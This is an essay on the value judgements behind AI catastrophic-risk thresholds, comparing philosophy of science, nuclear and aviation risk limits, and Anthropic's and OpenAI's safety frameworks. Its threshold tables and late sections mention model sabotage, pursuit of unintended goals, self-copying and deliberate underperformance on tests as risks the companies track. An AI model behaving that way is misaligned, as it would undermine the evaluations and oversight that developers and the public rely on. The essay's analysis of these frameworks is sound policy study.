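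In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova examines scientific claims that rely on such words. She calls a claim "mixed" if it asserts a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of the variables presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is that people with long commutes tend to have lower well-being. Before testing this, researchers must decide whether well-being means pleasant feeling, life satisfaction, or good functioning. Their choice can change the result. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that a high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth makes people better off depends on the measure.

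"This model makes a catastrophe more likely" is mixed in the same way. It is a causal claim, but somebody has to decide which losses are bad enough to count as a catastrophe.

One way to take a value judgement out of the science is to put it in an if-clause. Alexandrova draws this proposal from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who distinguished endorsing an ideal from estimating how closely something fits it. A psychologist can assert that *if* well-being means good functioning, happiness sometimes impedes it, without endorsing that definition. Many capability thresholds can be treated the same way. An evaluator can report that a model would help one in ten graduates make a pathogen without having an opinion on whether that is too many. The value judgement is then in the choice of threshold, which the evaluator can leave to somebody else.

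Alexandrova doesn't think scientists can separate the two neatly. Somebody still has to choose the definition in the if-clause, and ordinary people disagree about it even within one community. Value judgements also keep coming up during the research. In a weapons test, for example, evaluators might have to decide whether to count a beginner as successful if a supervisor stepped in to prevent an accident. She also doesn't want scientists to hand every such judgement to philosophers or voters, because that would waste what the scientists have learned. Because researchers on divorce knew its consequences, they came to see it as a possible opportunity for growth as well as a loss. A biologist who has watched many beginners fail at the same step has similar knowledge about which kinds of help are worth worrying about.

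She identifies two dangers in mixed claims. Scientists may impose values that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may not notice that they have relied on values at all. A company risks both mistakes if it announces that its model isn't dangerous but doesn't define "dangerous".

Her remedy is for researchers to state their value judgements, check whether different judgements would change the result, and consult the people concerned if they would. The second step matters a good deal for AI. A model that can't help anyone grow a pathogen falls below the biological threshold whether the limit is a hundred deaths or a million, so public agreement on the number wouldn't change the result. When the result depends on the number, she would have experts, policymakers and a sample of the people affected deliberate together. She admits this would be expensive and might not work.

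Alexandrova's argument applies only partly to AI. Theories of well-being differ on what is good for people, whereas hardly anyone disputes that an epidemic is bad. Disagreement over a biological threshold is therefore mostly about amounts. For a harm such as manipulation, people also disagree about what counts as harm, since one person may see an injury where another sees ordinary advertising.

### When the evidence is strong enough

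Even if everyone agreed on what "dangerous" meant, tests would leave some doubt about whether a particular model was dangerous. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that deciding how much doubt to accept is an ethical matter. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

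A simple calculation applies this to AI. Let C be the cost of a safeguard that turns out to be needless, and let L be the loss if a dangerous model goes without one. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected cost of applying the safeguard is (1 − p)C, because its cost is wasted only if the model is harmless. The expected cost of going without is pL. The safeguard is the better choice when

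pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + L).

With C set at 1, a person who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless safeguard has a cut-off of 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. Someone who thinks it is nine times as bad has a cut-off of 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If both accept a test result that puts the probability of danger at 4 percent, the first person applies the safeguard, because her expected loss is 3.96 without it and 0.96 with it. The second releases the model without the safeguard, because his expected loss is 0.36 without it and 0.96 with it.

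They would have agreed on the decision if the tests had put the probability at 0.5 percent or 30 percent. Better evidence can therefore end some disputes without any agreement on values, by moving the probability outside the range between the two cut-offs. The decision also depends on how much of the loss the safeguard would prevent. If it would prevent only a quarter, her cut-off rises to about 4 percent and the decision becomes close.

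The cut-off also depends on whose losses count. If a company pays the whole cost of the safeguard, would bear only a tenth of a loss of 99, and considers only itself, its cut-off is about 9 percent. It would release the model at 4 percent, even if it accepted her estimate of the total harm. Some people would reject the calculation because they don't think any saving could make up for a higher chance of mass death.

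Testers could instead report the 4 percent and let somebody else choose the cut-off. Rudner objected that reporting 4 percent already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 4 percent, which also requires a judgement about evidence. His objection does not fully settle the matter, since a tester can report a range and say how uncertain it is. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. MacGillivray (2019) proposes accounting for values in a structured analysis of the decision instead of mixing them informally into the risk assessment. This would have a clear advantage for AI, because outsiders could see and dispute the figures for C and L.

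But testers make many smaller judgements before they have a probability to report. The philosopher Heather Douglas illustrates this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* with a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers. A pathologist re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven did so at the paper industry's request in 1990. The three examinations gave different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify some of the growths, so they voted and counted four votes as consensus.

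How dangerous dioxin looks depends partly on whether the pathologist classes doubtful growths as harmless or as cancer. Regulators who receive only the total number of cancers can't correct for this. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its rules. The data also didn't settle whether dioxin has a safe dose, so scientists had to decide. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that assumed there was none, such as the United States.

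People who evaluate AI models face similar choices when they mark an ambiguous answer as helpful or useless. Small samples can also hide real risks. The dioxin study had about 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a rise of one percentage point in cancer. In the earlier invented example, a model raises a beginner's chance of making a weapon from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If 50 beginners tried with the model's help, there is about a 60 percent chance that all of them would fail, and a company that took this result as proof of safety would miss a tenfold increase in risk.

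Douglas doesn't think values can replace evidence, and wanting a model to be safe is no reason to believe it is. She also accepts that the consequences of error hardly matter when there is almost no doubt. More accurate tests would therefore make inductive risk less important. But they wouldn't make "dangerous" a purely descriptive word, because Alexandrova's point about definitions holds even when the evidence is certain.

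### Kasirzadeh's critique of an early framework

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) found six problems of this kind in version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy. She treated the policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company inferred it from a model's capabilities and test results and assigned the model an AI Safety Level, a numbered grade that determines the safeguards. Such a measure should be valid, meaning the grade reflects the actual risk, and reliable, meaning different evaluators would give the same grade.

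Two of Kasirzadeh's objections concern Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. The definition covered devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, for example, that an AI model directly caused and that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Kasirzadeh objected that several models might together cause a catastrophe that none could cause alone. She also objected to the word "directly", since a model might contribute to a disaster through an arms race or a gradual loss of trust in institutions.

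Kasirzadeh could find no clear justification for the numbers, and asked why the figure shouldn't be 10,000 deaths or 100,000. If 2,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage would be just enough to qualify, the definition also equates one death with $100 million of damage. Anthropic may never have intended this, but she is right that choosing the numbers raises questions of authority as well as method. A developer could argue for a higher number of deaths to keep its model at a lower level.

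Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on biosafety levels, which stop at four, but set no upper limit on its own. It had yet to work out the details of its fourth level and anything above it, and Kasirzadeh feared that it could keep postponing strict safeguards to levels it hadn't defined. She also argued that red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, can't cover every possible misuse, and that developers needed to be answerable for grading a dangerous model too low.

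Anthropic published a major revision two weeks later, probably too soon to be a response. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says the revision added new capability thresholds and based evaluations partly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The revision helped with the undefined levels, although Anthropic was still working on the thresholds that would require its fourth level of safeguards. By 2026 the policy listed its thresholds in a table, and that April Anthropic had to clarify the one for AI research after readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer.

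Safety cases can also reduce the reliance on red-teaming because they draw on several kinds of evidence, but they haven't removed the doubt. AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* says that Anthropic became increasingly uncertain about when a model crosses a threshold over two years of using the policy. The same revision, version 3.0, introduced published risk reports and external review, which make the developer somewhat more accountable. Kasirzadeh had proposed both panels to oversee the grading and financial obligations tied to its accuracy. The financial obligations would be a much stronger incentive.

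Her objections to the definition of catastrophe have had less effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found in 2026 that companies often neglect outside factors, such as who the attackers are, when they link capabilities to harm. Another such factor would be the other models an attacker could combine with the company's own. Companies have also done little to justify their numbers, since most capability thresholds still don't state how severe or likely the harm would be. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Without a number, the judgement about which risks are acceptable is harder to find and no better supported.

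Kasirzadeh wanted international working groups of AI researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers to justify the numbers. She was proposing agreement among experts, with no stated role for the general public. She also suggested a precautionary approach to the higher levels, in which developers would have to show that a model is safe. In the calculation above, that means giving L a very high value relative to C. The working groups would have to defend that choice too, and their technical knowledge wouldn't be enough.

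### Whether AI is a special case

One objection is that every safety standard contains choices like these. Rudner took his examples from factory quality control. American regulators accept a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer from some chemicals, and scientists commonly accept a 5 percent chance of a false positive by convention. Few people think the public must agree on those figures before anyone can use them, so it isn't clear why AI should be different.

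The objection defeats the argument that thresholds need public agreement simply because they contain value judgements. By that reasoning, the standard for belt buckles would need it too. But it doesn't follow that AI companies may make these judgements alone. The first count of tumours in the dioxin study came from a chemical company, but a government agency could order another count and set the limit. People who accept other safety standards without a vote may be relying on that kind of oversight.

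AI also differs in how much doubt remains after testing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare AI with older industries. Nuclear engineers can largely specify how a reactor might fail. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 divided accidents into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. A general-purpose model can fail or be misused in too many ways for anyone to list them all. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods of modelling risk, but there is no agreement on what those are. The choice of cut-off decides more cases when the probability of danger might be anywhere from 0.5 to 20 percent than when everyone accepts an estimate of 4 percent.

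This is a difference of degree, and it may shrink as methods improve. National limits on dioxin differed a hundredfold even though the chemical was much studied. Anyone who thinks AI is an ordinary case should also expect its developers to explain themselves by the usual standards. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed one developer, it found no sign that the company had considered whether its approach departed from the norms of other industries, or had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable.

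## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), the scientist William Lowrance separated measuring risk from judging safety, two tasks that people often confuse. Scientists measure risk by estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Lowrance defined a thing as safe if people judge its risks acceptable, and that judgment depends on what they value. Biologists could therefore measure exactly how much an AI model adds to the danger of an attack without learning whether the model is safe.

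The two tasks overlap more than this suggests, because the pathologists in the dioxin study needed judgement even to count tumours. Even if they had all agreed on the count, Maine would still have had to decide how much cancer to allow. Lowrance's distinction does not settle who should make such a decision or how they would arrive at a number.

### What people put up with and what they accept

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) describes two ways to find out what risks a society accepts. Researchers can survey people, or they can infer the answer from recorded statistics. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, took the second approach in a 1969 *Science* article. He assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies, and that accident records would therefore show that balance.

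Starr compared an activity's deaths per hour of exposure with a money value for its benefits. He valued voluntary activities such as skiing by what participants spent on them, and involuntary exposures such as living with electric power by an estimate of what they added to people's incomes. People seemed to accept risks about a thousand times greater when they chose them. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as dangerous. Starr counted only deaths and regarded the work as a first step.

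Judging which risks are acceptable by what people already put up with assumes that they accept those risks, and they may not. A man may drive an unsafe car because he can't afford a better one or doesn't know it is unsafe. The method is even weaker for AI, which has no long accident record. Using a chatbot shows at most that someone accepts a risk to herself, not that she accepts the risk of a stranger using it to make a pathogen.

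In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly how much risk was acceptable. They recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters in Oregon and gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants rated the present risks or benefits of each item, then judged how much riskier it could acceptably be or how much safer it ought to be. They also rated the risks on nine characteristics, such as whether people chose, understood and dreaded them.

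The participants thought most of the 30 items were too risky, which counts against Starr's assumption. They also saw little connection between the items' current risks and benefits. But they would accept more risk from items with greater benefits, much as Starr had supposed. They would also accept more risk when it was voluntary, familiar or under a person's control.

A small group from one civic organisation can't speak for a country, and people can tell a researcher that cars should be safer without giving anything up. The survey still showed that people care about features of a risk that a death rate doesn't measure. But neither method produces a decision. The average participant's willingness to accept a risk doesn't explain why someone who rejects it should have to bear it.

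### How regulators chose their numbers

Koessler and colleagues looked at risk limits in several industries and concluded that most regulators had copied theirs from another industry or country. This may explain why so many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Regulators agree much less about large accidents. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and the industry.

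The best-known figures also measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

| Limit | Value | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear, unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 a year | Death of one member of the public from accidents at a plant |
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | The same |
| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | One kind of catastrophic failure in one aircraft |
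| US nuclear safety goal | 1 in 2,000,000 a year | Early death of an average person living within a mile of a plant |

If a plant's risk falls in the wide band between the British figures, its operator must keep reducing it until the cost of any further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The figures grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1987 the inquiry's inspector recommended that the safety authority publish its view of tolerable risk, so that the public, experts and Parliament could discuss it.

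The aviation figure looks far stricter than the others, mainly because of its units. European guidance that uses the same figure explains where it came from. Aircraft had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per ten million flight-hours. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year could meet the limit for each failure and still have a 3 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe from any of them. The regulators based the limit on the existing accident record and assumed that passengers accepted that level of risk.

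The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took much longer. In 1954, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public and left the NRC's predecessor to decide what that meant. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, officials approved reactors for two decades without stating how much risk they were accepting. They had no way to calculate it until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC explain its safety philosophy better.

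An expert advisory committee drafted the first set of goals in 1980. The NRC history calls the choice of criteria a "predominantly social and political task", and the draft shows why. The committee proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity, roughly a year's output from a large reactor, and a goal of fewer than two. Pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for the same amount of electricity. Under the draft, operators would have spent up to $1 million to prevent a delayed death from cancer and $5 million to prevent an early one, though no measurement could show that an early death is five times as bad.

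The NRC then held workshops, invited public comment on a draft, adopted goals for a trial period in 1983 and settled on a final version in 1986. The goals limit the risk from a plant to a thousandth of the risk that people nearby already run, as What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* explains. Americans' yearly risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, which gives the figure of one in two million for early deaths. A parallel goal covers cancer deaths among people living within ten miles. The NRC uses the goals to judge whether reactors in general need new rules, not to approve or reject individual plants. It didn't need the public's agreement to adopt them.

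### Why equal numbers of deaths may not be equally acceptable

Limits on an individual's risk can miss something that matters to people, as a comparison of two hazards shows. In a country of 340 million people, about the size of the United States, suppose that the first hazard gives each resident a one-in-a-million chance of death every year. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 3.4 million people at once. The expected number of deaths is the same:

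340,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 340 a year

3,400,000 × 1/10,000 = 340 a year

Each resident's risk is also the same under both hazards, if everyone is equally likely to be a victim. The second hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person in a hundred, so each resident's risk of dying from it is one in a million. Both hazards are exactly at the British limit for a broadly acceptable risk.

Many people would still think the second hazard worse. If 3.4 million people died at once, hospitals would be overwhelmed and supplies of food and power might fail, so the disaster would probably kill more people than the calculation includes. The second hazard's estimated probability is also much harder to check. The first hazard would kill close to 340 people every year, so statisticians would soon notice if the true risk were twice as high. The second would probably kill nobody for centuries. Even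 if its true probability were ten times the estimate, there would be a 97 percent chance of seeing no disaster in 30 years.

These reasons should persuade someone who cares only about the number of deaths. Giving extra weight to a catastrophe simply because it is horrifying is harder to defend. If a government can use the same money to prevent either 340 scattered deaths or an expected 100 deaths from a possible catastrophe, more people will die on average if it chooses the second option.

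Regulators have disagreed about how much extra weight to give accidents that kill many people at once. The NRC's advisory committee proposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. Applied as an exponent, it makes 3.4 million deaths in one event count about 20 times as much as the same number of separate deaths. The Dutch nuclear limit, which Koessler and colleagues describe, gives large accidents far more weight. It allows an accident that kills 10 people a yearly probability of one in 100,000, and each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the allowed probability a hundredfold, so the limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is one in a billion. If the same rule applied to 3.4 million deaths, a 1 in 10,000 chance would exceed the limit about a trillion times over. The Dutch rule was meant for single nuclear plants, but an AI developer that borrowed a limit from another industry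 would have to choose between rules that differ this much.

### Risk limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose setting a limit on risk and working back from it to a capability threshold. Because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, they want the limit to inform the choice of threshold but not determine it. Fixing the limit in advance should make it harder for a company to decide, once it has an estimate, that the estimated risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to make the estimate come out low. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, so that the person who estimates the chance of acquiring a pathogen doesn't also estimate the chance of releasing it.

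Whoever sets the limit has to make three trade-offs. The first is between harms and benefits. Maritime regulators borrowed from aviation a ratio of deaths to benefits, and measured the benefits by companies' revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a model that helped to discover a vaccine might benefit millions of people who never paid its developer. The second is how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, which the British system handles with its middle band. The third is how strict to be when the danger is uncertain, since a stricter limit results in fewer missed dangers but more needless safeguards, which is the choice between C and L in the earlier calculation.

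They would leave these choices to regulators because the harm would fall largely on outsiders, and a company has less reason to count it. Until regulators act, they would rather have companies set limits than have none. They say that benefits should be considered when deciding where the limit goes, but they would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lenient, if the capability is beneficial enough. This fits poorly with their case for regulators, because the company would be counting the benefits a second time, after seeing its estimates.

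*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Deepika Raman and colleagues at Berkeley, is stricter about this. It holds that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, though regulators should give guidance on weighing benefits against lesser risks. Taken literally, this is nearly true by definition, since a risk worth bearing for its benefits wouldn't be intolerable. But it means that a developer that reached the threshold could no longer argue that its model was too useful to hold back.

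Raman and colleagues also trust probability estimates less. They would set thresholds well below the dangerous level, for example at a capability halfway to that of a human expert. They are especially cautious about models whose weights the developer will publish, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model. They also cover slower harms such as widespread discrimination, whereas Koessler and colleagues concentrate on threats to public safety and security.

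The two proposals are closer on who should decide. Raman and colleagues want governments to set the acceptable level of harm, after deliberation that includes researchers, civil society and the communities at risk. Developers would have to prove that they stay within that limit. Raman and colleagues argue that industry can't set the limits alone, partly because damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poor one. They cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 percent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. These are experts' views on company control, so they are weak evidence of what the public would accept.

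### The dispute over marginal risk

Both groups have to decide which risk the limit applies to. AI didn't create the danger of biological attack, so it seems unfair to count all of it against a new model. Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer a limit on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. They would state this added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

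The baseline moves as new models are released, so small permitted increases in risk can add up. Suppose a beginner has a 0.1 percent chance of making a weapon without AI, and a rule lets each new model add up to 0.3 percentage points to the chance with the best model already available. If ten developers release models in turn and each adds 0.2 points, they all obey the rule, but the beginner's chance rises to 2.1 percent, 21 times what it was. If the baseline had stayed fixed at 0.1 percent, the second model would have broken the rule by bringing the total increase to 0.4 points.

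Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope. They accept comparison with ordinary tools such as internet searches, and think comparison with other models can be informative, but they don't want a release to depend on it. Their objection is strongest for models with published weights, because nobody can withdraw them after release. The rival model used as the baseline can still be withdrawn if it runs only on its developer's computers. Koessler and colleagues see the same danger in counting models that rivals are expected to release, since each company might then be reckless because it expects the others to be.

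A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it can require the tenth developer to hold back a model when an attacker can already get nearly the same help from a rival's. Holding back then prevents very little harm, and users lose whatever good the model would have done. Marginal risk is the right measure of what that developer's decision changes, but it shouldn't determine how much danger the public lives with, because each developer considers only the risk it adds and nobody decides on the total. Only someone with authority over all ten developers could limit the total, so the choice of baseline depends partly on who is in charge.

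### Have AI developers taken over a democratic decision?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and write mainly about military uses of AI. They say American safety limits came largely from "broad democratic deliberations" among elected representatives, regulators and experts, even during the Cold War. In their view, technologists now decide how many deaths are acceptable, because AI developers have chosen their own tolerance for risk and justified it by pointing to a race with China and to speculative threats to human existence.

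They rely heavily on Starr, who held that a technologist in a democracy should measure risks and leave the decision to others. But Starr himself proposed the nuclear limit they give as an example. His *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981) suggested an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, about the level of the everyday risks that people normally accept, and a much lower target for designers. Although he only proposed the limit, a proposal is odd evidence of democratic deliberation, especially one from the founder of the electricity industry's own research institute.

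Starr's lower target is also inconsistent, because he gives it as 10⁻⁸ and as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. The mistake appears in the abstract of his article, and Khlaaf and Myers West repeat it. Starr describes the target as about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. That fits 10⁻⁸ if the smallest risk is one death a year per million people, but it doesn't prove which figure he meant.

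The history of the other limits supports only part of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument. Experts drafted the American nuclear goals, industry bodies submitted their own proposals, and the public could comment. The aviation figure came from accident records and a convenient assumption. Britain held a public inquiry, but its citizens never voted on the limit of one in 10,000. "Broad" overstates the agreement behind any of these limits. But the nuclear limits came from an authority that Congress had created and could overrule, and that didn't profit from the plants it regulated. A company that sets its own capability threshold meets neither condition. Their complaint against AI developers is therefore sound, even though the nuclear precedent is less democratic than they make it out to be.

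It is less clear that the nuclear limits could be adapted for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI developers to demonstrate specific levels of reliability, as builders of safety-critical equipment do. The strictest category they list requires a system to fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If failures were random, about 30,000 successful trials in a row would give 95 percent confidence of meeting that standard. But people who want a weapon don't make random requests. They look for wording that gets past the safeguards and reuse it, so a failure rate from ordinary trials could badly understate the danger.

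They also insist that engineers can assess safety only for a particular use in a particular setting, so they object to general tests of capability. This is a fair criticism of what such tests can prove. It also makes the nuclear approach harder to apply, because a developer that releases a general-purpose model can't know all its uses in advance. The American goals protect people who live near a plant, and Starr wanted those neighbours to benefit in return for their exposure. But a pathogen made with a model's help could kill people anywhere, including in countries whose governments had no part in setting the limit.

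Nuclear risk estimates have never been as solid as the comparison implies, either. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaigning group, objects that they assume plants always meet safety requirements, although more than a thousand violations are reported every year. It also objects that they treat reactor vessels as fail-proof and workers as less error-prone than experience shows. The NRC's advisers admitted in 1979 that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but they still thought numerical goals would give that judgement something to measure against. Starr left a gap between his upper limit and his design target to allow for error. If the target was 10⁻⁸, the actual risk could be 10,000 times higher than estimated without breaching the limit.

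The advisers' draft also limited how often certain hazardous conditions could arise inside a reactor, rather than relying on estimates of deaths alone. Its goal was no more than one large-scale melting of the fuel in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers could estimate how often that would happen more easily than how many people would die afterwards. AI capability thresholds similarly set a limit at a stage that comes before the harm and is easier to observe. But the nuclear advisers had a model of how a melted core could lead to deaths, so they could say roughly what their limit would achieve. AI developers have much less to go on for estimating how many deaths a capability might cause, and a regulator that took over the decision would start with the same gap in its knowledge.

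## The reasons companies give for their thresholds

Governments have begun to make rules for advanced AI, but companies still write most capability thresholds themselves and publish some of their reasons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in mid-November the newest entry on the company's policy page was a risk report from August. Anthropic may revise the policy again, since UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company was considering an update to keep humans in control of AI development.

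OpenAI promised in August 2026 to rewrite its rules but appears to have published no replacement by December, which leaves the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in force. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a related framework, for safety cases during training, as still in progress. Google DeepMind revised its framework that month, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

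### What the thresholds say

Anthropic and OpenAI worry about similar things but draw the lines in different places.

| Danger | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons that could be catastrophic | High: meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat |
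| Novel weapons | Replacing scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could design and release a weapon as harmful as Covid-19 | Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a regulated or new one without human intervention |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets; Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention |
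| Automated AI research | Replacing the company's whole research staff, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: the equivalent of a mid-career assistant for every researcher; Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 |
| Sabotage by the model itself | Being trusted and capable enough that sabotage could plausibly make a later catastrophe much likelier | No threshold, but a subject of research |

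OpenAI calls a capability High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented kind of route. A model at the High level needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI hadn't worked out those development safeguards when it published the framework, so it says it will halt development if a model reaches the Critical level until it has done so.

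Google DeepMind also has two kinds of level. Its September revision added lower "tracked" levels to its critical ones for weapons and for misalignment, where models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against each kind separately.

Small differences in wording can change whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model can help a biology graduate make a known poison but not spread it. On a plain reading, the model has crossed OpenAI's High threshold, which mentions only creating the threat, but not Anthropic's, which also requires help using the weapon. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, which the company revised in May 2026, is more specific. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that, without the model's help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a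 few hundred top specialists.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most elaborate, and there are two ways to cross it. One is that models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means "within a factor of 5". If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work for $5 billion would still count. This allowance is sensible, because a company might pay extra for faster research, and the price would probably fall. But the policy doesn't explain why the factor is five instead of two or ten.

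The other way is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. Because gains in AI multiply, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the rate has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain.

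Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly have caused much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

The July revision settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools bring it back to normal. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the threshold isn't crossed because the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold should detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. Someone who worries that researchers will lose track of what their models are doing might set a lower threshold, since the models in this example do much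 of the work. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. A company moving three times as fast because of AI could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold and short of OpenAI's. Both companies say a large acceleration is dangerous mainly because new risks could appear faster than people can deal with them, but that doesn't show whether the danger begins at two times or five.

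### Why some harms have no threshold

For OpenAI, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. This is much clearer than "many people", the wording in its 2023 definition. The company says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve, but that reason would support a threshold of 10,000 deaths equally well.

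The first version of Anthropic's policy used almost the same figures as OpenAI uses now, and Kasirzadeh complained that Anthropic's figures had no clear justification. In version 3.4, Anthropic gives no figures. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", with threats to human existence and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples, and expressly declines to adopt any statutory definition. Where a law such as California's SB 53 sets specific numbers, Anthropic deals with them in separate compliance documents, so that the policy can concentrate on the risks the company considers most important.

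Dropping the numbers removes an arbitrary choice, but the phrase that replaces them is vague. A cyberattack that killed 5,000 people would be a severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but under Anthropic's, reasonable readers could disagree about whether it had destabilised a global system. The comparison with Covid-19 in the novel-weapons threshold is easier to apply, because people know roughly what that pandemic did.

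OpenAI's framework also defines five criteria for tracking a capability. The harm must be plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path to it from the capability, and measurable, meaning that tests can closely track the potential for it. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

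These criteria help explain why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. Propaganda existed long before chatbots, so only a change in its scale or cost could be new, and a slow decline in public trust is neither immediate nor clearly impossible to repair. But the criterion of immediacy excludes gradual harms by design. By contrast, Google DeepMind's framework still lists manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks, according to Rijo.

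The requirement that a harm be measurable reflects the state of testing, not how bad the harm would be. OpenAI therefore keeps a second list for dangers it can't yet test well or whose causes it doesn't yet understand, including models that survive and copy themselves, or that deliberately do badly on tests. It promises to study these and, in some cases, to adjust its safeguards. Similarly, Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons in principle, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. These are good reasons for deciding what to test first, but they are little guide to which harms people would most want to prevent.

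### Threat models and expert advice

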